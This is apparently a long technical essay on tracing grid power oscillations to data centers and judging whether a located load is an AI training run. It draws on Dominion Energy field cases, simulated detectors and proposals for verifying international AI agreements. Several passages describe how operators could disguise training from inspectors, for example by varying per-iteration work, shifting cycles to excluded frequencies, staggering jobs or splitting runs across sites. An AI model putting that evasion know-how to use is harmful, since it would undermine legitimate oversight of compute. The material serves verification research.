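The voltage change in such a test can be tiny. If *R* were 1 ohm, an illustrative value, a 12 MW change in active power would move a 230-kilovolt voltage by about 50 volts, or 0.02%. Comparing the signals at one frequency over many cycles makes such a small response detectable.

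### Why the outage did not cause the swings

The engineers then examined spectrograms, which show how a signal's spectrum changes over time, for the whole day of the outage. The line at P went out at about 18:05. The spectrum of line C–D changed clearly at that moment, but similar frequencies had been present earlier in the day, and the outage had mainly made them stronger. The spectrum at Load 2 showed no change that matched the outage.

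The first comparison was misleading because the data center's cycling had subsided shortly before the outage, for reasons internal to the site. The "before" spectrum came from this quiet period, so the 0.40 Hz peaks seemed new. The quiet period is also evidence that the data center was the source, since the peaks did not stand out on the line while its load was calm.

The outage made the swing on line C–D larger by removing the other path. If the two paths had shared a 12 MW swing equally, line C–D would have carried 6 MW before the outage and all 12 MW afterward, even though the data center's behavior had not changed.

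An ordinary energy detector would probably have misled operators here, because it cannot distinguish a new oscillation from an old one that has moved to a different line. For a sine wave, the RMS energy on the line would have doubled in this example, from 2.1 to 4.2 MW. The actual contrast was sharper because the load had been quiet just before. Mishra and colleagues found that energy between 0 and 8 Hz rose significantly after the outage, and they expect that a standard RMS detector would have led operators to classify the event as instability.

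### Why the nearest power plant did not respond

Repeated power swings can wear out generators. Shamseldein and colleagues see a credible risk of early component failure when sustained fluctuations at a generator exceed 1 to 2% of its rated power. The plant electrically nearest to the data center has four identical gas turbine units totaling 700 MW, so that threshold is about 1.8 to 3.5 MW per unit. If the whole 10 to 15 MW swing had gone to this plant, each unit would have taken 2.5 to 3.8 MW.

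To measure the plant's response, Mishra and colleagues used proper orthogonal decomposition, which splits a set of signals into shared patterns:

$$x_m(t) = \sum_i U_{mi}V_i(t)$$

Here *x_m* is the power measured at place *m*, *V_i* is a pattern in time, and *U_mi* is how strongly that pattern appears at that place. Unlike a Fourier transform, the method is not limited to sine waves, so it suited a load whose cycle was neither smooth nor perfectly regular. The engineers first replaced each reading with its change from the previous one to remove slow trends. The strongest pattern matched the data center's cycling and barely appeared at the four generating units.

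The swing had dispersed at substation D, where the area joins the wider network. Besides line C–D, this substation has two transformers to the 500-kilovolt grid and three other 230-kilovolt lines. If these five paths had shared the swing equally, each would have carried 2 to 3 MW. Even if one of them had led directly to the plant, each unit would have received less than 0.8 MW, under 0.5% of its rating.

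The absence of a response to the 0.4 Hz cycle during the outage does not rule out a response at 0.2 Hz. The same data center cycles more often at 0.2 Hz, which is closer to the Eastern Interconnection's natural mode at 0.24 to 0.25 Hz. With the damping that NERC measured in 2019, the simple resonance formula gives an amplification of about 2.5 at 0.2 Hz, compared with 0.6 at 0.4 Hz. The effect in Virginia would probably still be small, because loads near the edges of a grid usually excite such modes most, and Virginia swung much less than Florida in the 2019 event.

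The dispersal also limited who could have found the source. The decisive measurements came from the data center's substation and the lines that supply it. A 15 MW change would move the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by only about 0.0004 Hz, too little to see in a single reading from an outlet recorder. The power plant's measurements alone would have given no sign that a nearby data center was cycling.

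### A year of changing cycles

Mishra and colleagues next asked whether the data center's behavior in July 2025 was typical. Load 2 had entered service in June 2024, so they had about a year of data. At 30 frames per second, a year contains almost a billion readings for each signal, so they used the coarser copies that Dominion's data platform stores alongside the originals. These copies behave much like moving averages, which preserve slow swings, and the analysis needed only frequencies below 1 Hz. The team tracked the size of the current, which is a good substitute for power where the load connects through converters.

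| Fundamental frequency | Cycle length | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again in the record |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | Most often; its frequency drifted in December 2024 but was steady in 2025 |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | Only from nearly a year after the load entered service, including July 2025 |

Each pattern lasted at least several days before another replaced it. Mishra and colleagues do not know whether the drifting 0.2 Hz pattern of 2024 and the steady one of 2025 had the same cause.

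These changes make the site's normal behavior hard to define. A threshold based on the summer of 2024 would reflect a 0.7 Hz cycle that was gone by the following summer, and an analyst looking for that cycle would not have recognized the data center in July 2025. All three frequencies fall within the 0.15–1 Hz band of the Bonneville Power Administration's detector, so a detector of that kind could miss a switch from one to another if the total energy stayed the same.

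Two of the same engineers later developed a method that finds such changes automatically by dividing a long recording into periods with similar spectra (Mishra and Delaree, 2026, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*). They tested it on artificial signals and on Dominion's measurements of an AI training load and of an oscillation involving a data center's backup power equipment. They also criticize existing models of AI training loads for mostly assuming that a load's statistical behavior stays the same over time.

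### What the engineers did not establish

The July 2025 trace ends at an electrical feeder. Mishra and colleagues call the 0.4 Hz swing a "load duty cycle" but do not identify the software, the model or the phase of computing behind it. They say talking to data center customers helps explain such behavior but is impractical for a large number of sites.

There is good reason to suspect AI training. All three frequencies lie within the 0.05–1 Hz range that Krajacic and colleagues give for training loads. The strong second harmonic fits a job that spends most of each cycle computing, although the published details are not enough to calculate the duty cycle. Mishra and Delaree also write that their earlier work used more than a year of data from "an AI training load." This is probably the same data center, but they do not name it or say which jobs it was running. *Which Data-Center Load Models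 Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of load models, discusses the 0.40 Hz cycle as an example of swings from AI training. That interpretation is reasonable, but the review adds no evidence from inside the data center.

The evidence rules out the outage as the cause much more firmly than it rules out a control problem at the site. A badly timed controller could also pulse for days and be unaffected by the loss of a line. The three successive frequencies fit a series of computing jobs better than they fit one faulty device, but they do not show what those jobs were.

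The size of the swing is also a poor guide. The earlier estimate for a 200 MW site assumed that demand fell by 40%. The same percentage drop at this site would be 40 MW, about three to four times the swing Dominion measured. The site may have been running below full capacity, only some of its chips may have been working on the job, or equipment may have been smoothing the load. The published measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

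### Other swings traced to data centers

Other published field cases are less complete, and most involve electrical equipment instead of computing. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data center power systems, lists four oscillations at or near data centers. It attributes three mainly to unstable controls and classifies only one, in the Midwest in 2023, as a forced oscillation.

An analyst could easily mistake the equipment problem in the Midwest case for training. According to NERC's *Characterization and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (2025), power electronics at a large data center unintentionally disturbed the grid once a second, a rhythm that would also fit one-second training iterations. But each disturbance set off an 11 Hz oscillation that soon died away, whereas a training load would switch between high and low power. In a spectrum, regularly repeated bursts like these produce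 lines at multiples of 1 Hz that are strongest near 11 Hz, where the harmonics of a square-wave load would be weak.

NERC also describes a cryptocurrency mine whose power demand began to swing by about 25 MW from peak to peak after a telecommunications failure elsewhere disrupted its load controls. The grid operator told the mine to cut its demand, which fell by 298 MW in 25 seconds. The computers were probably doing their usual work, but the control fault made the site's demand oscillate.

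In the 23 Hz Texas case, the operator could test the suspected source directly. Shamseldein and colleagues report that the swings shrank substantially only after the large load reduced its demand. Dominion's engineers did not need to interrupt their customer, but the quiet spell before the outage gave them a weaker version of the same test. A deliberate reduction is better evidence because the operator chooses its timing, so a coincidence is less likely.

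NERC also shows the load profile of a known AI training site over two minutes and, in more detail, over five seconds, with a periodic pattern that persists throughout. It reports that demand at xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis can change by 35 to 70 MW or more within a minute when training starts or stops. Because the workload was already known in both examples, they help an analyst learn what training looks like but do not test whether someone could trace it from grid measurements.

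Better instruments at the sites would make it easier to connect the two kinds of evidence. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of grid engineers, recommends high-resolution metering at each facility, not just on the feeders. In a case like Dominion's, such meters could show whether a cycle comes from the whole site or one building. If the servers and cooling equipment had separate meters, the readings could also show which was driving the cycle.

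## Deciding whether the located load is a training run

After tracing an oscillation to a data center, an analyst knows that something there draws power in a regular cycle, but not what that something is. It could be AI training, another kind of computing, a cooling system or a fault in the power equipment. To choose between them, the analyst compares how well each explains the oscillation and how common each is at similar sites.

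### Rival explanations

| Cause | Signs that point to it | Why it can look like training |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable converters or backup power supplies | Frequency above 5 Hz; strong swings in reactive power; starts or stops when grid conditions change | Can last for hours |
| Cooling controls | The cycle continues when the computers are idle, or follows the weather | Steady swings in active power |
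| Power controls on the chips | Frequency stays the same from job to job | Can fall between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Demand is normally flat and changes on command | A control fault can make the whole site pulse |
| Industrial processes | Another customer on the same line; stops between batches or shifts | Large, repeated swings in active power |
| Fine-tuning | Deeper dips and shorter jobs | Has the same two-phase cycle |
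| Batched inference | Follows user demand, or ends with the batch | Servers may repeat the same steps together |

Frequency alone rarely shows whether a load is a training run. PNNL associates AI training with both fast and slow oscillations, and slow ones have several other possible causes. ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025) describes cloud data centers that run their cooling on variable-speed drives and place their computers behind uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which take over when the grid fails. The controls in either system could start to cycle. Analysts cannot easily test this by simulation because, according to Yazdanpanah (2025), existing models do not represent large loads accurately enough for oscillation studies.

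Mining computers work independently, so a cryptocurrency mine's power draw should not pulse unless something coordinates them. Fine-tuning is harder to distinguish from training. In Ko and Zhu's model, their frequency ranges overlap, but fine-tuning's power draw pulses mainly in the early stage and then stays high and nearly constant. Whether fine-tuning counts as training depends on the rule the analyst is checking.

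Power draw during ordinary inference is less regular because servers keep adding and removing user requests. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, warn that servers processing only prompts under steady demand, or running a large batch of evaluations, could produce a power cycle like training's. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, nobody has yet established whether the methods for serving language models produce such narrow-band swings.

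### Dominion's 14.7 Hz oscillation

In June 2022, staff at three substations in Dominion Energy's territory reported flickering. The measurements led to a cluster of data centers, but the cause was power equipment, not computing. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues reconstructed the event from several months of PMU data.

The data centers were on a 115-kilovolt network with few generators nearby. At 2:05 a.m., four units at a 267-megawatt hydroelectric plant went offline, and the voltage began to oscillate. The oscillation stopped about two hours later, shortly after a STATCOM (a device that supplies or absorbs reactive power) began absorbing 71 megavars.

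The engineers first checked the frequency. Their PMU data had 30 frames per second, so a 15.3 Hz oscillation would have looked the same as one at 14.7 Hz. A fault recorder had saved six minutes of waveforms around the start of the event, and the waveforms confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz, though it drifted from 14.8 to 14.6 Hz as the voltage recovered.

Next, they compared the swings on the surrounding lines. The largest were in reactive power and flowed outward from the data centers. The two nearby solar plants were not involved, since they could not supply reactive power at night. A computing load would have caused swings mainly in active power, as in Dominion's later 0.4 Hz case.

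The voltage also dipped sharply once a second, and the dips were deeper for about 10 seconds of every minute. A search for one-second training iterations would have picked them up as a steady line at 1 Hz, with harmonics, but they were brief pulses, whereas Ko and Zhu's training model stays at low power for 20 to 45% of each iteration. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a data center's duty cycle might explain the deeper dips, although they don't identify the load responsible.

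The dips helped explain the main oscillation because each deep one set off a short-lived swing at 10 to 11 Hz. The engineers could track the damping of an otherwise hidden mode by measuring how quickly these swings died away. They searched the archive for similar events and examined seven. In each, the mode had lost almost all its damping before the frequency jumped and a sustained oscillation began. The mode had also become stronger during an outage of a nearby line and from May 2022 until the day before the June events.

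Mishra and colleagues concluded that a controller had become unstable and was swinging between its built-in limits. That makes the event a limit cycle, not a forced oscillation in the strict sense. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units caused the oscillation.

Location alone would have identified the right site but led to the wrong explanation. The high frequency, the reactive power and the loss of damping all suggested that controls caused the oscillation.

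### A test for training at the facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues developed a test for the slow cycle of training in a facility's total power. It is meant to distinguish whether a data center is doing the inference it has declared or a large training run instead. The data are all simulated.

To model training, Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model, which includes random variation between iterations, and added a slower drift because overheating chips, congested networks and other problems can slow a real run for seconds to hours. Ko and Zhu could compare their model with public power traces only qualitatively, but researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta found it consistent with their experience.

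The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software schedules requests and did not check it against measured power. It combines a constant load with random fluctuations from 0.1 to 4 Hz and short bursts when servers process new prompts. They deliberately made it noisy, so it has more power in the search band than training does, but no steady spectral line.

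The large job uses 90% of the computing power in each simulation. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs use the other 10%, whether the large job is training or inference, so the test must find the large run's line among several weaker ones.

An ordinary periodogram spreads a drifting line over many frequencies. The proposed test instead uses a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a line as its frequency changes. It divides five minutes of data into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each spectrum has 23 frequency bins, 0.0625 Hz apart. The tracker then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

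$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j(k_j)-\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

*N* is the number of frames and *k_j* is the bin chosen in frame *j*. *L_j* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power in that bin to the median power in the frame. The second sum subtracts one point for each bin that the path moves between frames.

A line 20 times as strong as the median scores ln(20), or about 3, if it is steady, and about 2 if it moves one bin in every frame. The threshold is about 0.91, a score that inference alone exceeds in 1% of five-minute records.

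| Drift in iteration frequency (standard deviation) | Viterbi tracker | Search for a peak at a fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% detected | 98% detected |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

At a drift of 1.5 Hz, which is extreme for a cycle near 1 Hz, the tracker still detected 96% of the training runs. A second fixed-frequency test, which requires the cycle's period to stay constant, detected no more than 3% at any drift.

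These results assume a meter that takes 20 readings per second, does not average them and has little noise. The meter noise is 4 watts on a machine that draws up to about 1,100. In the search band, it is about 10,000 times weaker than the fluctuations of inference, so ordinary meter noise hardly matters. Slow readings and filtering matter much more:

| Meter or wiring | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
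| 2 to 20 readings per second, without averaging | nearly 100% |
| 1 reading per second | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | no better than chance |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings per second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| Wiring that removes half the swing around one frequency | at most 2 percentage points lower |
| Wiring that removes 90 to 100% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz | 45–63% |

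A one-second average covers a whole cycle at 1 Hz, so the high and low phases cancel. At two readings per second, iterations faster than 1 Hz appear at false frequencies, where the tracker can still find them. If the meter filters out those faster swings before sampling, it would need at least 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole band.

Five minutes of data is enough for one test, but repeating the test every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would give about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results of many five-minute records in a running test that has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over a whole day.

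They also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise the cycle. The most effective was to vary how much work each iteration did. Its strongest form hid the cycle in 73% of the five-minute records without slowing the chips down, but the running test still flagged 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would need a similar amount of extra computation.

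The simulated meter is much closer to the computers than most grid instruments are. It measures only the facility's own power, and the model assumes that the wiring and power supplies pass the swing through unchanged. A PMU at the point of interconnection is close to this arrangement and reports often enough. On a distant line, other customers and the grid's natural modes add fluctuations that the simulations leave out, so the simulated detection rates do not apply there. The search band also starts above 0.2 Hz, the frequency at which Dominion's data center cycled most often, although a strong second harmonic at 0.4 Hz could still reveal the cycling.

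### Why a detected cycle does not prove training

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only when the alternative is inference without a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also built three classifiers that use more features of the power trace. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried five simulated loads that were not training:

- a program that performs every training step but throws away each update;
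- a program that calculates the corrections to a model without applying them;
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle;
- a power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz;
- inference requests that arrive in waves at 0.9 Hz.

Every classifier labeled all five programs as training in at least 97% of the records. Better software would not help distinguish the first program from real training, because their power traces are the same.

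The chip's power controller is the most realistic concern. On an A100, an NVIDIA data center chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a component at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management. It appeared when the load varied but not when the chip was idle or the load was constant. Controllers on separate chips should not be synchronized, so the combined swing of 10,000 chips would be about 100 times that of one chip, whereas training synchronizes the chips and makes the combined swing 10,000 times that of one. Power management is therefore a less likely explanation for a swing of tens of megawatts than for a faint spectral line.

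An inspector with access to a site could list the steady spectral lines that its equipment produces when no training is running, and exclude them from later searches. Gravitational-wave researchers keep similar lists. However, an operator who knew the list could hide a training run by shifting its cycle to one of the excluded frequencies.

### Measurements closer to the chip

Studies that measure individual chips can distinguish training from other work more directly, but they use information that does not reach the grid.

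| Study | Data | Measuring point | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | Whole facility | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Measured | Sensors on the chips | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Measured | Power cable of one chip | 97% accuracy |
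| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Measured | Power cable of one chip | At least 99.9% of training records flagged |

Rahman and Tajdari took readings only once a second, a rate at which the simulated facility meter mostly failed. Their method still worked because it used nine signals, including memory use, temperature and data traffic. They tested nine types of GPU, and their other workloads included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. About 3% of the non-training workloads set off a false alarm. For the hardest disguised jobs, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

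Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that took 10 million readings per second but could not register anything below 34 Hz, so it missed the slow cycle that matters to the grid. They recognized training largely by the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters and its power briefly dips. Power supplies and thousands of other chips would probably blur such details before they reached a PMU. Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record examples of idle time and declared inference, then flagged anything that looked different. This check can fail without warning if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the examples.

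*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether different kinds of training share a pattern in power use over time. The experiment used rapid readings from a single GPU, with training runs of Llama language models as the reference. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the reference, while inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image model, were farther away. Training runs of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. The method may therefore miss training that differs from its reference runs.

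The pattern in the ICML study comes from a single GPU, which does not have to wait for thousands of others, so it differs from the large cycle in a data center's demand on the grid. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one fully loaded A100 by only about 0.4%. The ICML result supports monitoring inside a data center, but it is little evidence of what a utility could recognize from outside.

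### From a steady line to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a steady line should change an analyst's opinion. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 30% of similar sites are training a large model. A steady line appears at 60% of the training sites and 10% of the others. The probability of training at a site with a line is then

$$P(T\mid L)=\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}=0.72$$

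*T* means that a site is training, and *L* means that it shows a steady line. Of 100 such sites, 30 would be training, and 18 of those would show a line. Another 7 of the 70 sites that aren't training would also show one. So 18 of the 25 sites with a line would be training, or 72%.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, called the prior:

| Prior probability of training | After finding a line | After finding no line |
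|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |

A high prior may be reasonable for a large site built for AI, but it would be wrong for a search through every large customer on a grid. If 10 of 1,000 customers were training, the search would flag 6 of them along with 99 customers that were not.

The 10% rate for other sites is just as important, and nobody has measured it. The simulated test counted false alarms only from ordinary inference. Its figures, 96% detection and 1% false alarms, would raise the 72% to about 98%, but the result would be about 79% if one in ten of the other sites ran something periodic that always triggered the test.

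More evidence can raise the probability, but only if it helps distinguish training from other causes of the line. Suppose the cycle's frequency also changes every few weeks, as if one job had replaced another. If such changes occur at half of the training sites that show a line but only a tenth of the other sites that show one, observing them would raise the probability from 72% to 93%. Finding the same line on a second PMU would add much less, because a line caused by a faulty controller would also appear on both.

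### What the signal can show about a run

If the load is a training run, its fundamental frequency gives the iteration time, provided the analyst has not mistaken a harmonic for the fundamental. A lasting change in that frequency suggests a new job, different settings or a hardware problem. The times when the pulsing starts and stops give a rough schedule for the run.

Interruptions to training can also be visible. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing data center power, reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, both at the end of iterations and, every few minutes, during checkpoints, restarts or faults. A break in the pulsing therefore does not by itself mean the run has ended. Longer dips at regular intervals would suggest checkpoints, while irregular ones would suggest failures, but an analyst would need records from near the site to tell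 the two apart.

An analyst cannot identify the model from the iteration time, which depends on the model's size, the batch size, the chips, the network and how the developer divides the work, so very different models can have the same one. The waveform also does not show who is training the model. An analyst would need other evidence to establish that, such as leases or company records.

Power also gives only a loose limit on the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

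$$P=rF+P_0$$

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. A meter shows only *P*. Many cheap operations can draw the same power as fewer expensive ones, and an operator can change the cost by changing the number format, the data or the chip's voltage. An A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

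Measurements on A100s showed how much work an operator could hide behind a plausible power record. In the worst case, the upper limit was 116% of the maximum work the machine could have done in its declared number format. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%. The strictest extra checks, including the ability to rerun the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9%.

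Those figures are for a perfect meter of total power. The oscillation alone gives even less information, because it shows the difference in power between the high and low phases but not the average. If the operator is not hiding anything and the analyst knows the chips and the number format, total energy can still give a useful rough estimate.

### Several jobs at one site

A large data center may run many training jobs at once. If 16 jobs each swing by 5 MW exactly in step, their combined swing is 80 MW. If their timing is unrelated, the combined swing is typically about 20 MW, because it grows with the square root of the number of jobs.

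Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, asks whether jobs that start independently could synchronize. They could influence one another through a shared power limit, because the site slows the chips when total demand is high, which changes the timing of every job. In theory and simulations, a fast control system moves the jobs out of sync, but one whose response lags by more than half an iteration (1.25 seconds for a 2.5-second cycle) can synchronize them. Nobody has yet tested this at a working data center.

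Even a fast control system may not fully desynchronize nearly identical jobs. The jobs can form groups whose power swings cancel at the iteration frequency but reinforce one another at a multiple of it. For two groups half a cycle apart, that multiple can be twice the iteration frequency. An analyst could then mistake many jobs for one job with a shorter iteration.

An operator can also stagger the jobs' start times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) compares ways of starting several jobs whose power draw cycles at about 1 Hz, at a site that draws about 15 MW on average. When the cycles were closely aligned, the site's power varied by 4.7 MW from peak to peak. Random delays reduced this to 3.5 MW, and carefully chosen delays reduced it to 3.2 MW. Each job still pulsed as before, so a smaller swing at the site would not mean less training.

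Kimpson and colleagues found that their tracker still raised an alarm when the largest run used only 20% of the computing power. But the rest went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which produce lines of their own, so the result does not show that the tracker could find one small training run at a site that mostly serves users. If the rules allow small runs, the analyst also has to decide which job a line belongs to and how large that job is, and power measurements alone are only weak evidence for this.

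### One job at several sites

A developer can also split a single run among several data centers, and each site then shows only part of the job's power swing. Rahman and Tajdari discuss a version of this called compute structuring, in which a developer spreads a run over several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold.

If the sites exchange corrections in every iteration, they all wait for the slowest one, so their power draw pulses at exactly the same average frequency. PMUs can detect this because their clocks are synchronized. Two unrelated jobs at 0.400 and 0.401 Hz would drift apart by a full cycle in about 17 minutes, so two sites that keep the same timing for many hours are probably working on one job. The analyst should compare the power flowing into each site, not the voltage, because a swing from one data center can move the voltage at another.

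The link is much weaker if the sites exchange corrections only occasionally. Suppose each site completes 500 iterations of about 2.5 seconds before an exchange. Each site would follow its own rhythm, and the only sign they shared would be a pause roughly every 21 minutes. An analyst who looked only at the 2.5-second cycle would count several smaller runs instead of one large one.

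## Using the method for oversight: known sites, hidden sites and smoothed loads

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would have to check what declared data centers are doing and look for undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat these as separate goals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Measuring oscillations suits the first goal much better than the second, because a declared site can have an instrument at its own point of interconnection.

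### Checking a known site

The locations of large AI data centers are already known, as Krajacic and colleagues point out, so an inspector can skip most of the tracing. A PMU at the site's grid connection records the power swing before the grid amplifies or disperses it.

This kind of check needs no access to the developer's chips, code or data. Suppose a developer has agreed to stop training at a 200 MW site and use it only for inference. If the site pulsed at 0.4 Hz before the pause and still does a week later, the inspector has a reason to ask questions. The inspector can also check the developer's logs against the record. If a log shows that a run failed at 3:10 and restarted at 3:25, the pulsing should stop and resume at those times. To go undetected, a false log would have to match measurements that the developer may not control.

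The check is less useful where several customers share a connection. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, operators can measure the waveform at the point of interconnection but generally cannot tell which of several neighboring facilities contributes most to an oscillation. A data center that shares its connection with a power plant is similarly hard to check because an instrument at the connection records only the difference between the plant's output and the computers' consumption.

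Instruments inside the site can provide more information. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors in declared data centers as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Secure computers would check that the work a developer declares is genuine, for example by repeating parts of it. The total computing in that work would then have to match the amount inferred from the meter readings. This comparison requires a good estimate of how much power each job should use. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem, along with developing suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

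Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less hopeful about identifying computing workloads from their power use. They call it "likely difficult" when a government is trying to evade the rules, although inspectors with temporary access to the code could collect correctly labeled examples. They see more promise in limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange. For example, a group of 128 chips could communicate freely among themselves and send text to users, but not send out the much larger model updates that a bigger training run needs.

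Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review would take years to develop, but PMU records are already available at some sites. These records show when the power pulsed, and instruments inside the site could add evidence of what the chips were computing.

### Looking for an undeclared site

Several verification proposals already include power monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes passive monitoring, which uses grid data obtained by espionage, and active monitoring, which uses devices that measure activity on the grid. The verifier would estimate a site's computing from its energy use and check whether the site is larger than the agreement allows. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only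 large violations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found power monitoring in five of them as a way to detect hidden computing. They analyze a search of utility records for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant, day and night. The smaller the site, the more ordinary customers look like it:

| Computing capacity, in H100 chips | Continuous demand | Other customers with similar demand |
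|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

Power demand alone does not identify an AI site, even at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection by any method to become much harder below that size. Some proposed rules would cover much smaller sites, and one of the agreements they review would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

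Koopmanschap and Barten, like Wasil and colleagues in their discussion of energy monitoring, rely on how much energy a site uses and how steadily, and do not propose tracing oscillations. Oscillation tracing is also not among Baker and colleagues' six layers or the main approaches that Scher and Thiergart summarize. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips, covert sites may be hard to detect, and a developer can spread one run over many sites.

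Oscillations could still add to these proposals by helping to distinguish training clusters from other large loads. A paper mill and a training cluster can use the same amount of electricity each month, but there is no obvious reason for the mill's demand to pulse every 2.5 seconds. Tracing can also point toward a site that has no instrument of its own, as it did in New England in July 2017, when energy flows on nearby lines narrowed the search to a few power plants.

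The method would work better as a second step than as a first. If a randomly chosen large customer has a 1% prior probability of training, a steady line raises that probability to only 6% under the illustrative rates used earlier. If utility records first narrowed the list to customers with a 10% probability, the same line would raise it to 40%. An inspector could then put a recorder near each of the remaining sites.

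Small sites are hard to detect because their signals are weak. The data center that Dominion's engineers traced swung by 10 to 15% of its 100 MW rating. A 10 MW site that behaved the same way would swing by 1 to 1.5 MW from peak to peak. With the same illustrative noise as in the earlier periodogram example, detecting it would take 11 to 25 minutes of steady pulsing. A 1 MW site would take 18 to 41 hours, because a signal ten times weaker requires a record a hundred times longer. Few training runs would keep the same rhythm for that long without a checkpoint, a failure or a small change in speed. Searching for the oscillation therefore does not lower the 10 MW limit by much.

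Small sites are also the least likely to have instruments. Texas requires PMUs and fault recorders only at sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, according to *Large Load Performance Requirements* (Rashwan and Meridji, 2026), a report for ESIG. That is about 75,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. NERC has proposed registering computational loads starting at 20 MW, or about 20,000 H100s. An undeclared site of 10 MW would fall below both thresholds.

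A site that generates all its own power and has no grid connection sends no signal into the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity may make on-site generation more common. The power monitoring they describe also depends on the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government may not get. Recorders plugged into ordinary outlets don't need that cooperation, but they would barely register a 50 MW change on the eastern grid and could not trace a small swing to a building.

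All these methods become less reliable if an operator hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a search could then rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Other methods are a better starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test set from satellite pictures, though it missed all four below that size. Satellite imaging doesn't require permission from the country being observed. Sales and company records are also very informative. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A grid measurement could help confirm a suspicion raised by either source.

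### Why operators smooth their power

Even an honest operator has good reasons to reduce the swing. Repeated swings can damage generators, and *EasyRider* reports that some new data center projects have been refused because of the instability training could cause. NVIDIA says power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes three kinds of power smoothing and uses power readings from a large training job. Its results show what the methods can do in hardware tests and simulations, but it doesn't report a measured reduction in power swings for a whole working cluster.

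#### Added computation

The first method fills the pauses in training with extra work. When the chips stop computing to exchange data, a second program runs matrix multiplications on them to keep their power draw up, and it stops when training resumes. Microsoft's version, Firefly, could hold a chip's power as high as its rated limit while slowing training by less than 5%. The extra work wastes energy, and a fault in one program can crash the other. Firefly also uses many ordinary processor cores because it reads the chips' power every millisecond.

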